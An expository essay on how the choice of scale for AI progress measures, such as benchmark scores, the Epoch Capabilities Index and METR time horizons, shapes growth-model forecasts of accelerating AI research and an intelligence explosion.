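# Measuring research progress on a scale proportional to its impact, and what this means for forecasts of accelerating AI research

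## Why the scale of a progress measure matters

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) produces better AI systems, which now do a growing part of the research. Economists, forecasters and AI companies want to know how fast this research is progressing and whether it is speeding up. They need an output measure, which is any number used to express how much progress research has produced. Test scores are the most familiar. Other measures include the number of published papers, the computation needed to train a model of fixed quality, and the length of the tasks a model can finish.

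Much of the interest comes from the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a better one still. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the event by its pace: AI drives such an acceleration of AI progress that advances which would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms, data and methods do this alone, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. (A related phrase, "recursive self-improvement", has no settled meaning. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from an organisation that evaluates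 AI models, lists uses that run from any feedback of AI on AI research to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth.)

Several frictions could stop the process. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computation, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Whether the feedback overcomes these frictions depends on their relative rates. Nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion, so forecasters estimate those rates from past progress, and any errors in how that progress is measured carry over into their forecasts.

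### Ranks and amounts

Suppose a company releases three models a year apart, and everyone agrees that each is better than the one before. This ranking shows progress but can't show acceleration, which requires the gap between the second and third models to be larger than the gap between the first and second. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capability index, a single score for each model estimated from many tests, grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of data as over the two years before. This comparison is meaningful only if one index point near the bottom of the range represents the same amount of progress as one point near the top.

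The type of scale determines which comparisons a set of numbers supports. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the standard classification of scales. A British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without coming much closer to agreement. Stevens proposed the more tractable question of how one can change all the numbers on a scale without losing the information they represent.

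Temperature is a useful example because its measurement has moved from one type of scale to another. Early instruments called thermoscopes showed which of two bodies was hotter, but not by how much. Numbers that carry only this information form an ordinal scale, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits Joseph Black's work around 1760 with making it possible to distinguish thermoscopes from true thermometers, which also show how large a difference is.

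Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences in readings represent equal differences in temperature. Its unit and zero can be changed by replacing each value *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, and this is how Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios of readings are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 140 and 86, so the ratio is about 1.6 instead of 2. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it has a true zero. The same temperatures are about 333 and 303 kelvin, and their ratio of about 1.1 is the same in any unit that keeps that zero.

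A monotone rescaling keeps values in the same order but may stretch or squeeze the gaps between them, as taking logarithms or squaring positive numbers does. An ordinal scale loses no information under any monotone rescaling, but an interval scale keeps its information only if the rescaling is linear. Stevens used this to test scales. If a scale still serves its purpose after squaring or cubing its values, it is not an interval scale. Many AI test scores look doubtful by that standard. If we know only that better models score higher on a test, the squared scores would work just as well, and we can't infer anything about acceleration from either set.

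What we know about a scale can also fall between ordinal and interval. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) contrasts Celsius with survey answers, where nobody knows whether the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" equals the distance from "neutral" to "agree". We might still be confident that one gap is larger than another without knowing the size of either. That would be enough to claim that progress accelerated over equal periods, but forecasting also requires an estimate of how much faster it will become.

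### One history on three measures

The table shows four hypothetical models, released a year apart, that score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some measure of strength. It also gives the base-2 logarithm of strength and the percentage of questions each model gets right on a test, assuming that the odds of a right answer equal the square of strength. The second model's odds are therefore 4 to 1, so it gets 80% of the questions right.

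| Year | Strength | Logarithm of strength | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 80 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 94 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 98 |

Strength grows exponentially. Its logarithm rises by one unit a year, which looks like steady progress. The test score gains 30 points, then 14, then about 4, so a reader who saw only that column would conclude that progress was stalling. The columns describe the same models, and each is a monotone rescaling of the others.

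Moving the zero point also distorts growth rates. An interval scale allows adding 10 to every strength, which turns the series 1, 2, 4, 8 into 11, 12, 14, 18. Annual growth was a constant 100%, but now it rises from 9% to 17% to 29%, so exponential growth looks faster than exponential. Claims about growth rates therefore need a ratio scale, and most forecasts of an intelligence explosion contain such claims.

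Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, and on that scale the programs have improved roughly linearly. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord concludes that it is unclear which description is better, and that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

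The choice of scale matters most when someone extrapolates a trend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from a trend that doubles every seven months and interprets it as AI becoming "over three times more capable each year", which would make AI in 2030 roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. This interpretation is valid only if capability is measured on a ratio scale. If capability instead increases linearly with the logarithm of the quantity that doubles, the same trend gives about twelve equal steps of improvement by 2030. The article leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

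Even fitting a curve involves a choice of scale. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, and so found exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the raw horizons of the same leading models, and found that growth had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. In that fit, an error of one hour counts equally for every model, whereas in METR's it counts much more for the early, weak models. The S-curve has since failed as a forecast. A curve of that form levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, and newer models have gone well beyond that level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the company's Claude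 Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Ge and colleagues had offered the curve mainly to show how fragile such extrapolations are, and its failure tends to support that point.

Some conclusions survive a change of scale. The order of the models stays the same. The most extreme forecast, in which a measure passes every finite level by some date, also survives taking logarithms. Ord proves that if strength does this, its logarithm does it by the same date. The weaker claim that growth is faster than exponential may no longer hold after taking logarithms. The extreme forecast also does not carry over to a measure with a ceiling. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes can go to infinity on the day its share of correct answers reaches 100%, and there is nothing paradoxical about a system reaching 100% on some kind of task.

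### What "linear in impact" can mean

Equal steps on an interval scale represent equal amounts of some quantity, which has to be specified. People who want a better measure of research progress often ask for one that is "linear in impact", which can mean at least three things. The measure can be linear in effort, so that each unit takes the same amount of research wherever it falls on the scale. It can be linear in capability, so that each unit is the same gain in what AI can do, including how much research labour it can supply. Or it can be linear in economic or social value.

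An invented case shows how far these can come apart. A laboratory halves the computation needed to run a model, three times in a row, without changing the quality of its answers, and each halving takes ten researcher-years of work. On a fixed set of computers the laboratory runs copies of the model as automated researchers, and their number goes from 1,000 to 2,000, then 4,000, then 8,000. It also sells a customer a million answers a year at cost, and the price of an answer falls from 8 cents to 4, then 2, then 1. Measured by effort, the three halvings are equal steps. Measured by added research labour they grow, from 1,000 extra copies to 4,000. Measured by the customer's savings they shrink, from $40,000 to $10,000 a year. (Lower prices would probably attract more customers, so actual value need not shrink like this. It need not track the number of copies either.)

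For an intelligence explosion, effort and research labour are the readings that matter, because the feedback runs from labour to progress and back to labour. Value is more useful for predicting wages or prices. The capability reading is difficult to use because software can improve by doing old tasks with less computation or by doing tasks that no earlier system could do, and Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how one number should weigh the two. They note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Ord adds that a growth model built on efficiency alone describes an "efficiency explosion" and does not model the growth of intelligence itself.

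### From inputs to impact

Measures also cover different stages of the research process. Inputs are people and computation. Activity is what researchers do with those inputs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Outputs are better or cheaper models. Impact is what those models change, in the economy and in research itself. Company accounts can supply figures for inputs such as headcount or the division of spending between labour and capital, and time-tracking can supply some for activity. Claims about progress concern outputs and impact, which are harder to measure.

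A doubling at one point in this chain does not necessarily produce a doubling at the next. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person at Anthropic reached eight times its earlier level by 2026, with Claude, the company's own model, writing about 80% of the code. Code output is a measure of activity, and eight times as much code could come with far less than eight times the progress if the extra code is less valuable or if experiments still have to wait for computers. Estimates of how activity at Anthropic converts into output differ widely. Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall speed of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

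In an intelligence explosion, progress feeds back on itself, because better models supply research labour, which is an input to further progress. A forecaster then needs to know how much progress a given amount of labour yields, and how much labour a given amount of progress adds. METR calls the effect of better capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its model, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider a case in which AI does all of the research and no other bottleneck appears. They start from recent estimates that better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, halving the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Combining this with returns to research estimated from past data, they find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year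 and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The number of automated researchers a company can run depends most directly on inference efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to run a model at a given level of performance. The available estimates of returns to AI research use training efficiency instead, and nobody knows how similar the returns would be if measured by inference efficiency.

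## How the unit of output enters models of an intelligence explosion

Most mathematical forecasts of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that economists use for the growth of technology. Ord traces it to the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 built a growth theory around the observation that new ideas get harder to find. Applied to AI research, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ E^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software on whatever output measure the forecaster has chosen, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. *E* is effective research labour, in units of one human researcher, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The duplication parameter λ gives the effect of extra labour. If λ is 1, twice the labour produces twice the progress, and if λ is 0.5 it produces only 41% more. (Researchers who work at the same time partly repeat one another's work, which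 would put λ below 1.)

The idea-difficulty parameter β is easier to interpret after dividing both sides by *A*, which leaves the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ E^λ A^(−β)

If β is zero, a constant workforce keeps *A* growing exponentially. With any positive β, the growth rate of *A* falls unless research labour keeps growing. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate a constant workforce can achieve.

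### When AI supplies the labour

Automation makes labour depend on the technology. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that better software raises their effective number according to E = kA^η, where *k* is a constant. The conversion exponent η describes how strongly measured progress raises the supply of labour, so that each doubling of *A* multiplies effective labour by 2^η. Putting this into the previous equation gives:

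(dA/dt)/A = δ k^λ A^(λη−β)

Whether growth accelerates depends on the sign of the exponent λη−β, where λη is the boost that progress gives to research through extra labour and β is the drag from ideas becoming harder to find. The growth rate rises with every advance if λη is larger than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λη is smaller. Equivalently, growth accelerates only if the returns to research effort, r = λη/β, exceed 1.

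Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes this ratio, *r*, as a rate of return. It is the number of times the supply of automated labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is greater than 1, the resulting labour is more than enough for the next round of research.

The derivation leaves out the computation that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the condition as a sum instead of a ratio and then ask how well research labour can substitute for computation. If the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution below 1), a fixed stock of computers limits effective research input, however many automated researchers there are. Once extra labour stops adding to research, the value of η no longer matters, and growth accelerates without limit only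 if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But in that case a constant team of human researchers could also produce an explosion without AI.

### Changing the scale of A

Nothing so far says which output measure *A* should be. Suppose one forecaster uses *A* and another uses B = A^p, where *p* is some positive number. The chain rule gives dB/dt = pA^(p−1) × dA/dt. Substituting the growth equation and rewriting everything in terms of *B* produces:

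dB/dt = pδ E^λ B^(1−β/p)

This equation has the same form and the same λ, but the idea-difficulty parameter is now β/p. The second forecaster's exponent for the conversion into labour also changes, from η to η/p, because E = kA^η is equivalent to E = kB^(η/p). The two *p*'s cancel in the ratio λη/β, so both forecasters find the same *r*.

The two forecasters agree only if the second also rescales the conversion. If λ = 1, β = 0.8 and η = 1, then *r* is 1.25 and growth accelerates. If *B* is the square root of *A*, switching to *B* doubles the idea-difficulty parameter to 1.6 and the conversion exponent to 2, so *r* is still 1.25. Someone who estimates 1.6 from data on *B*, but assumes out of habit that research labour is proportional to *B*, gets an *r* of 0.625 and forecasts that progress will fade. This mistake is easy to make because data on past research can be used to estimate β but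 provide little evidence about how many researchers a better model will replace.

Tadepalli likewise says that the level of technology has no natural units, so data determine η and β only up to a common scale. Their ratio is easier to determine. Over a period in which *A* grows at a constant rate, growth in research input must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Therefore *r* is the growth rate of efficiency, meaning research output per unit of computation, divided by the growth rate of research input. This formula no longer contains *A*, but the scale problem remains in the numerator, which must be the growth rate of something proportional to research labour. Efficiency at running models qualifies if a copy of a model does the same work as before with less computation. A benchmark score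 would have to be converted into a quantity proportional to research labour, and nobody has measured that conversion.

Taking a logarithm changes the equation. If B = log A, then dB/dt equals the proportional growth rate of *A*, so exponential growth in *A* is a straight line in *B*.

The condition r > 1 therefore depends on defining "speeding up" as more doublings of *A* per year, or a rising slope in log *A*. If it instead means larger yearly gains in *A* itself, a much weaker condition is enough. The equation makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λη−β), so these gains keep growing as long as λη−β is above −1. For example, if λη−β is −0.5, *A* eventually grows roughly as the square of time. This growth can accurately be called either accelerating or slowing down, because the yearly gains keep increasing while each doubling takes longer than the one before.

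### A worked forecast

Chan, Winter and colleagues derive their forecast of a tenfold speed-up from this growth equation. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of published estimates for three fields of AI research, and they assume that effective labour is proportional to *A*, so η is 1. These values give an *r* of about 1.39.

The assumption that η is 1 is safe in one of the two cases Chan, Winter and colleagues consider. If *A* is inference efficiency, doubling it doubles the number of copies that fit on the same computers, so η is 1. If *A* is training efficiency, progress produces better researchers instead of more of them, and they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to *A*. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", and their calculation depends on it because it uses figures for training efficiency.

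The exponent λη−β is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings, which together take about 17 months.

If η is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, including the first doubling time of 4.5 months, doubling training efficiency adds 41% to effective research labour instead of 100%. The exponent λη−β becomes 0.70 − 1.01 = −0.31, so each doubling takes 24% longer than the last. After 17 months, *A* has doubled three times and its growth rate has fallen to just over half its starting value.

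| η | Extra research labour from one doubling of A | r | Second doubling (months) | Ninth doubling (months) | All nine doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.39 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 0.72 | 65% | 1.00 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.69 | 5.6 | 25 | 111 |

The tipping point is where λη equals β, at η = 1.01/1.40, or about 0.72. So the forecast depends on whether a doubling of training efficiency increases the effective research workforce by more or less than about 65%. The true increase could even exceed 100%, since having more researchers may not make up for a lack of quality.

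Even if η is 1, the speed of the acceleration is less certain than its direction. Whether growth accelerates depends on *r*, the ratio of λη to β, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Ord and Tadepalli both restrict λ to values of at most 1, but the average used here is 1.40. Lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would push *r* just below 1, but that would misuse the estimates, because the data constrain the two parameters jointly. If β falls along with λ so that *r* stays at 1.39, the difference shrinks from 0.39 to 0.28, and the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17.

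### Growth laws that reach infinity

When η = 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months, and *A* passes every finite level before then. Nobody expects this to happen, and Chan, Winter and colleagues note that such models break down in the limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only operate so fast. Ord compares the date to a singularity in a physical theory, which indicates that some force missing from the equations must take over before that point. The equation may still describe much of the growth in *A*.

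In the standard equation, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using powers of *A*. Consider the more general law dA/dt = f(A), where *f* can be any function that stays positive. A small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the total time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

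*A* reaches infinity at a finite date if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, so *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the integral grows without limit, like log A. The law f(A) = A log A lies between these two. Its growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so *A* eventually outgrows every exponential. But its integral also grows without limit, like log(log A), so *A* is finite at every date.

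| Growth law | A over time | log A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = √A | like t² | like 2 log t | No |
| dA/dt = A | like e^t | like t | No |
| dA/dt = A log A | like e^(e^t) | like e^t | No |
| dA/dt = A (log A)² | like e^(1/(t*−t)) | like 1/(t*−t) | Yes |
| dA/dt = A² | like 1/(t*−t) | like −log(t*−t) | Yes |

Ord gives one way the law A log A could arise. Let *A* be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from one another. Multiplying the number of researchers by the contribution of each gives A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued for the same law years earlier, partly because growth under it never reaches infinity. But the law occupies a narrow range, and Ord concedes that a little duplicated work, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find,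 could easily push growth out of it.

The blow-up condition also limits what anyone can learn from past data, because the integral covers every level of *A* up to infinity, while an estimate of *r* describes only the levels that researchers have already reached. Strong returns at later levels can make up for weak returns at earlier ones. Ord therefore treats a measured *r* above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion unless there is an independent reason to trust the form of the equation.

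### Which verdicts survive a rescaling

A change of variable shows which of these conclusions depend on the scale. Let B = h(A), where *h* is any smooth function that always rises, with slope h′(A). The chain rule gives dB/dt = h′(A) × dA/dt, and a small step dA in A corresponds to a step dB = h′(A) × dA in B. The time needed for the step is dB divided by dB/dt. The slope cancels, leaving dA divided by dA/dt, which is the time needed when progress is measured in A.

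Monotone rescaling therefore doesn't change the dates a model predicts. If the model implies that AI will match a particular level of performance in March, it implies March on every scale. If it implies that output will become infinite on some date, *B* also becomes infinite on that date, unless *h* has a ceiling, in which case *B* reaches the ceiling then.

Converting from *A* to *B* also preserves the ratio between two speeds at the same level of *A*. If two laboratories have equally good software and one improves it ten times as fast, the conversion multiplies both speeds by the same slope, so the ratio remains ten. Ord mentions the case in which automation runs the human-only path ten times faster, which would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. This comparison does not require an interval scale, because it is with what would otherwise have happened,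 not with progress at another level.

Rescaling by *h* usually changes comparisons of speed at different levels, because the slope of *h* differs between them. Chan, Winter and colleagues make such a comparison in their forecast. They measure progress in doublings, on the scale of log *A*, and forecast that it will be ten times as fast after 17 months as at the start. By then *A* is about 370 times its initial level, so on the raw scale the same path has *A* growing by about 3,700 times as much per month as at the start. A year's worth of today's progress will take five weeks only if a doubling late in the process is worth as much as a doubling now.

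Whether growth is "faster than exponential" depends just as much on the measure of output. If *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A*, then *A* grows faster than exponentially while log *A* grows exactly exponentially. The growth rate of log *A* also depends on the unit in which *A* is expressed, because the unit determines where the logarithm is zero. In the worked forecast, log *A* starts to grow faster than exponentially only when *A* passes about 13 units. That point is almost four doublings away if the unit is today's level, but *A* passed it long ago if the unit is small enough.

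### What A should measure

Some choices of *A* measure different quantities, not just the same quantity on different scales. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what *A* should represent in these models. Intelligence is a natural candidate, but researchers disagree about what it is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On that view, a measure of intelligence would divide capability by the data and computation used to obtain it.

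Efficiency avoids this dispute and has a true zero, which helps explain why so many models use it. Ord regards the resulting forecasts as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also spend their effort on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do some of both. However, efficiency could rise without limit without improving some important abilities. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. For tasks without such checks, Ord doubts that current methods would be enough even with unlimited computation.

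Time horizons have a similar weakness. A system with an infinite horizon would complete the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity. Ord adds that a horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, not how fast it works, so there is little reason to expect a rising horizon to make research cycles much shorter.

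Tadepalli replaces the single conversion from *A* to labour with two. A rise in *A* makes AI more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, with exponent η, and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do, with exponent μ. The returns to the first effect, efficiency, are λη/β, as before. The returns to the second, capability, are λμ/((1−σ)β), where σ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well one research task can substitute for another. An intelligence explosion requires each of these returns to exceed 1, however high the other is.

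If efficiency improves quickly but the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks slowly, those tasks limit overall progress. If AI learns new tasks quickly without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computers over more tasks. A forecaster who follows only one of the two channels will overestimate the chance of an explosion. Replacing *A* with a power of itself divides η, μ and β by the same number, so both ratios stay the same. However, the model treats quality and cost as interchangeable within any one task. It also never lets AI take over the last human task, so it does not apply to the fully automated case that Chan, Winter and colleagues consider.

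### How long one cycle takes

All the equations above assume that improvements feed back immediately. In practice, AI systems have to design, train and deploy a successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this loop takes the "generation time". Sound feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart has a generation time of only about a tenth of a second, so a continuous equation describes it well. In AI research, the delay ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model, through months for a new training method, to decades for a new way of making chips.

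If the generation time has a lower limit, *A* cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. The law dA/dt = A², under which *A* reaches infinity at a finite date in continuous time, produces growth like e^(e^t) when each cycle takes the same time.

Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and *A* must grow without bound over those cycles. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a case in 1985. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. By contrast,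 generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly. Their sum has no limit, so *A* stays finite at any given time, however much it improves per cycle. When the generation times shrink fast enough, adding a fixed amount to *A* in each cycle is sufficient.

Doubling times cannot replace generation times in this argument. If each cycle takes three months but multiplies *A* by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time falls toward zero while the generation time stays the same. In the worked forecast, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, although a large training run can last three months or more. If automated researchers benefit from better software only once every three months, with the same λ, β and η and the same first doubling of 4.5 months, growth per cycle passes ten times its initial value after about 33 months instead of 17. This is probably too pessimistic,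 since companies can also improve a model after its main training run and deploy the result sooner, but it shows that the delay matters even for finite amounts of growth.

Ord expects the generation time to fall as AI takes over more of the work, and then to reach a floor. If each cycle still improves *A* by a fixed proportion, growth would speed up during the transition and then become exponential again at a much higher rate, until *A* approaches some upper limit. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would fit the transition phase, so they would not show that *A* will become infinite in a finite time.

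The generation time is a duration, so it does not depend on the scale of *A*. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it separately for the main training run and for the later stage in which models learn from checkable tasks.

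## Benchmark scores, capability indexes and task length

Putting numbers into a growth model requires a history of *A*, and most published histories of AI progress come from tests. Researchers give each new model a set of tasks and score the results. The simplest score is the percentage of tasks completed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines percentages from many tests into one score per model, and METR's time horizon converts percentages into hours of human work. Progress since 2023 resembles one or two straight lines when measured by the index, but an exponential curve when measured by the time horizon.

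### Raw scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. As a count of correct answers, the score is on a ratio scale, so a model that scores 20% got twice as many right as one that scores 10%. But people mostly use the count as a sign of skill at mathematics or programming, and the relation between count and skill could have almost any shape, as long as one rises with the other.

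Benchmark scores can't distinguish levels of skill at the ends of their range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that very weak models and far weaker ones both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%. (On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing.) Models improve so quickly that they spend little time between the floor and the ceiling. Progress also appears to slow near the ceiling, regardless of how fast the models are improving.

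Uneven difficulty also distorts the middle of the range. FrontierMath, for example, contains 300 mathematics problems of several difficulty levels. According to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but this is only an ordinal comparison. The distortion can be large. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 100 and that a model solves every question below its own level. Of 100 questions, 80 lie between 40 and 50, and the other 20 are spread evenly over the rest of the range. Four successive models at levels 30, 40, 50 and 60 improve in equal steps, but they score about 7%, 9%, 89% and 91%.

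Test designers can't fully avoid this because they face a trade-off, which *A benchmark is a sensor* describes. Questions of similar difficulty pick up small improvements, but only within a narrow range. A test can cover a wide range by including questions of very different difficulty, but then it has so few at each level that the results are noisy.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Jumps in benchmark scores started an argument about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and it appears abruptly once model size or training computation passes a threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied to Wei and colleagues in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the metrics.

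If a ten-symbol answer counts as correct only when all ten symbols are right, a model that gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. Raising *p* in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 raises the score from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11%, 35% and 100%. A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's scale. If the benchmark reports only whether the hidden score exceeds some threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

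Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the same models on continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves, though they allowed that some real discontinuities might exist. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes this caveat and reports sudden changes that coincide across several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary.

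Other researchers have also found jumps that remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested snapshots of models taken during training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using accuracy and two continuous metrics, one of which was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Scores on all three metrics began to improve only after the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as a jump. Four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5 (the total gain of 85 points divided by the median step of 10), which is too low to count, although the last step is plainly a jump.

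So the choice of metric probably explains many, but not all, of the early examples. None of this work establishes which metric measures progress in equal steps. Accuracy per symbol makes progress look smooth, but someone who needs a working program may get nothing from one that is 90% right, so for them the all-or-nothing score could be closer to linear in value. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise argues that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task, not only its mathematical form.

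### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers the whole period from the GPT-3.5 of 2022 to the models of 2026. Epoch AI therefore joins 41 of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method that Ho and colleagues developed. The method assumes that the score of a model on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When *C* equals *D*, the score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty, so a benchmark with a high α separates models well, but only within a narrow range of capability.

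A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the observed ones. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two. If models that score 90% on the old benchmark score 50% on the new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the new one is about 2.2 units harder. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with an opponent in place of the benchmark.

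The index's zero and unit are conventions. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original scale and scores 150 on the current one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The index is at best an interval scale, so this score doesn't make Claude Fable 5.2 16% more capable than GPT-5.

Whether the scale has equal intervals depends on the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% put a model 0, 1, 2 and 3 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so the three gaps count as equal. Other S-shaped curves give different spacings. The table sets the gap from 50% to 73% at 1 and shows the size of the next two gaps under four curves.

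| Assumed curve | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cumulative normal distribution | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 1 − exp(−e^x), which approaches 100% quickly | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| exp(−e^(−x)), which approaches 100% slowly | 1 | 1.14 | 1.21 |

If a company's models earn these four scores in successive years, its progress is steady on the logistic curve, slows on the next two curves, and speeds up on the last.

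Lewis (2026), in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, makes the general version of this objection but regards the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem in practice. Other curves would change the size of particular gaps but leave the overall pattern much the same. Even replacing the scores with ranks changes little, since the correlation between the two is about 0.97.

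The differing slopes are a bigger problem. If every benchmark had the same slope, one unit of capability would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor everywhere, which is what makes Elo an interval scale. Instead, the factor is about 1.6 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.5 and about 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. Lewis adds that even with equal slopes, the equal steps would be steps in the tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly, and that tendency could be any increasing function of capability.

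Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This is because Ho and colleagues started with the simplest assumption, that performance rises in proportion to capability. They replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve only because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch warns that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. When it launched the index, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

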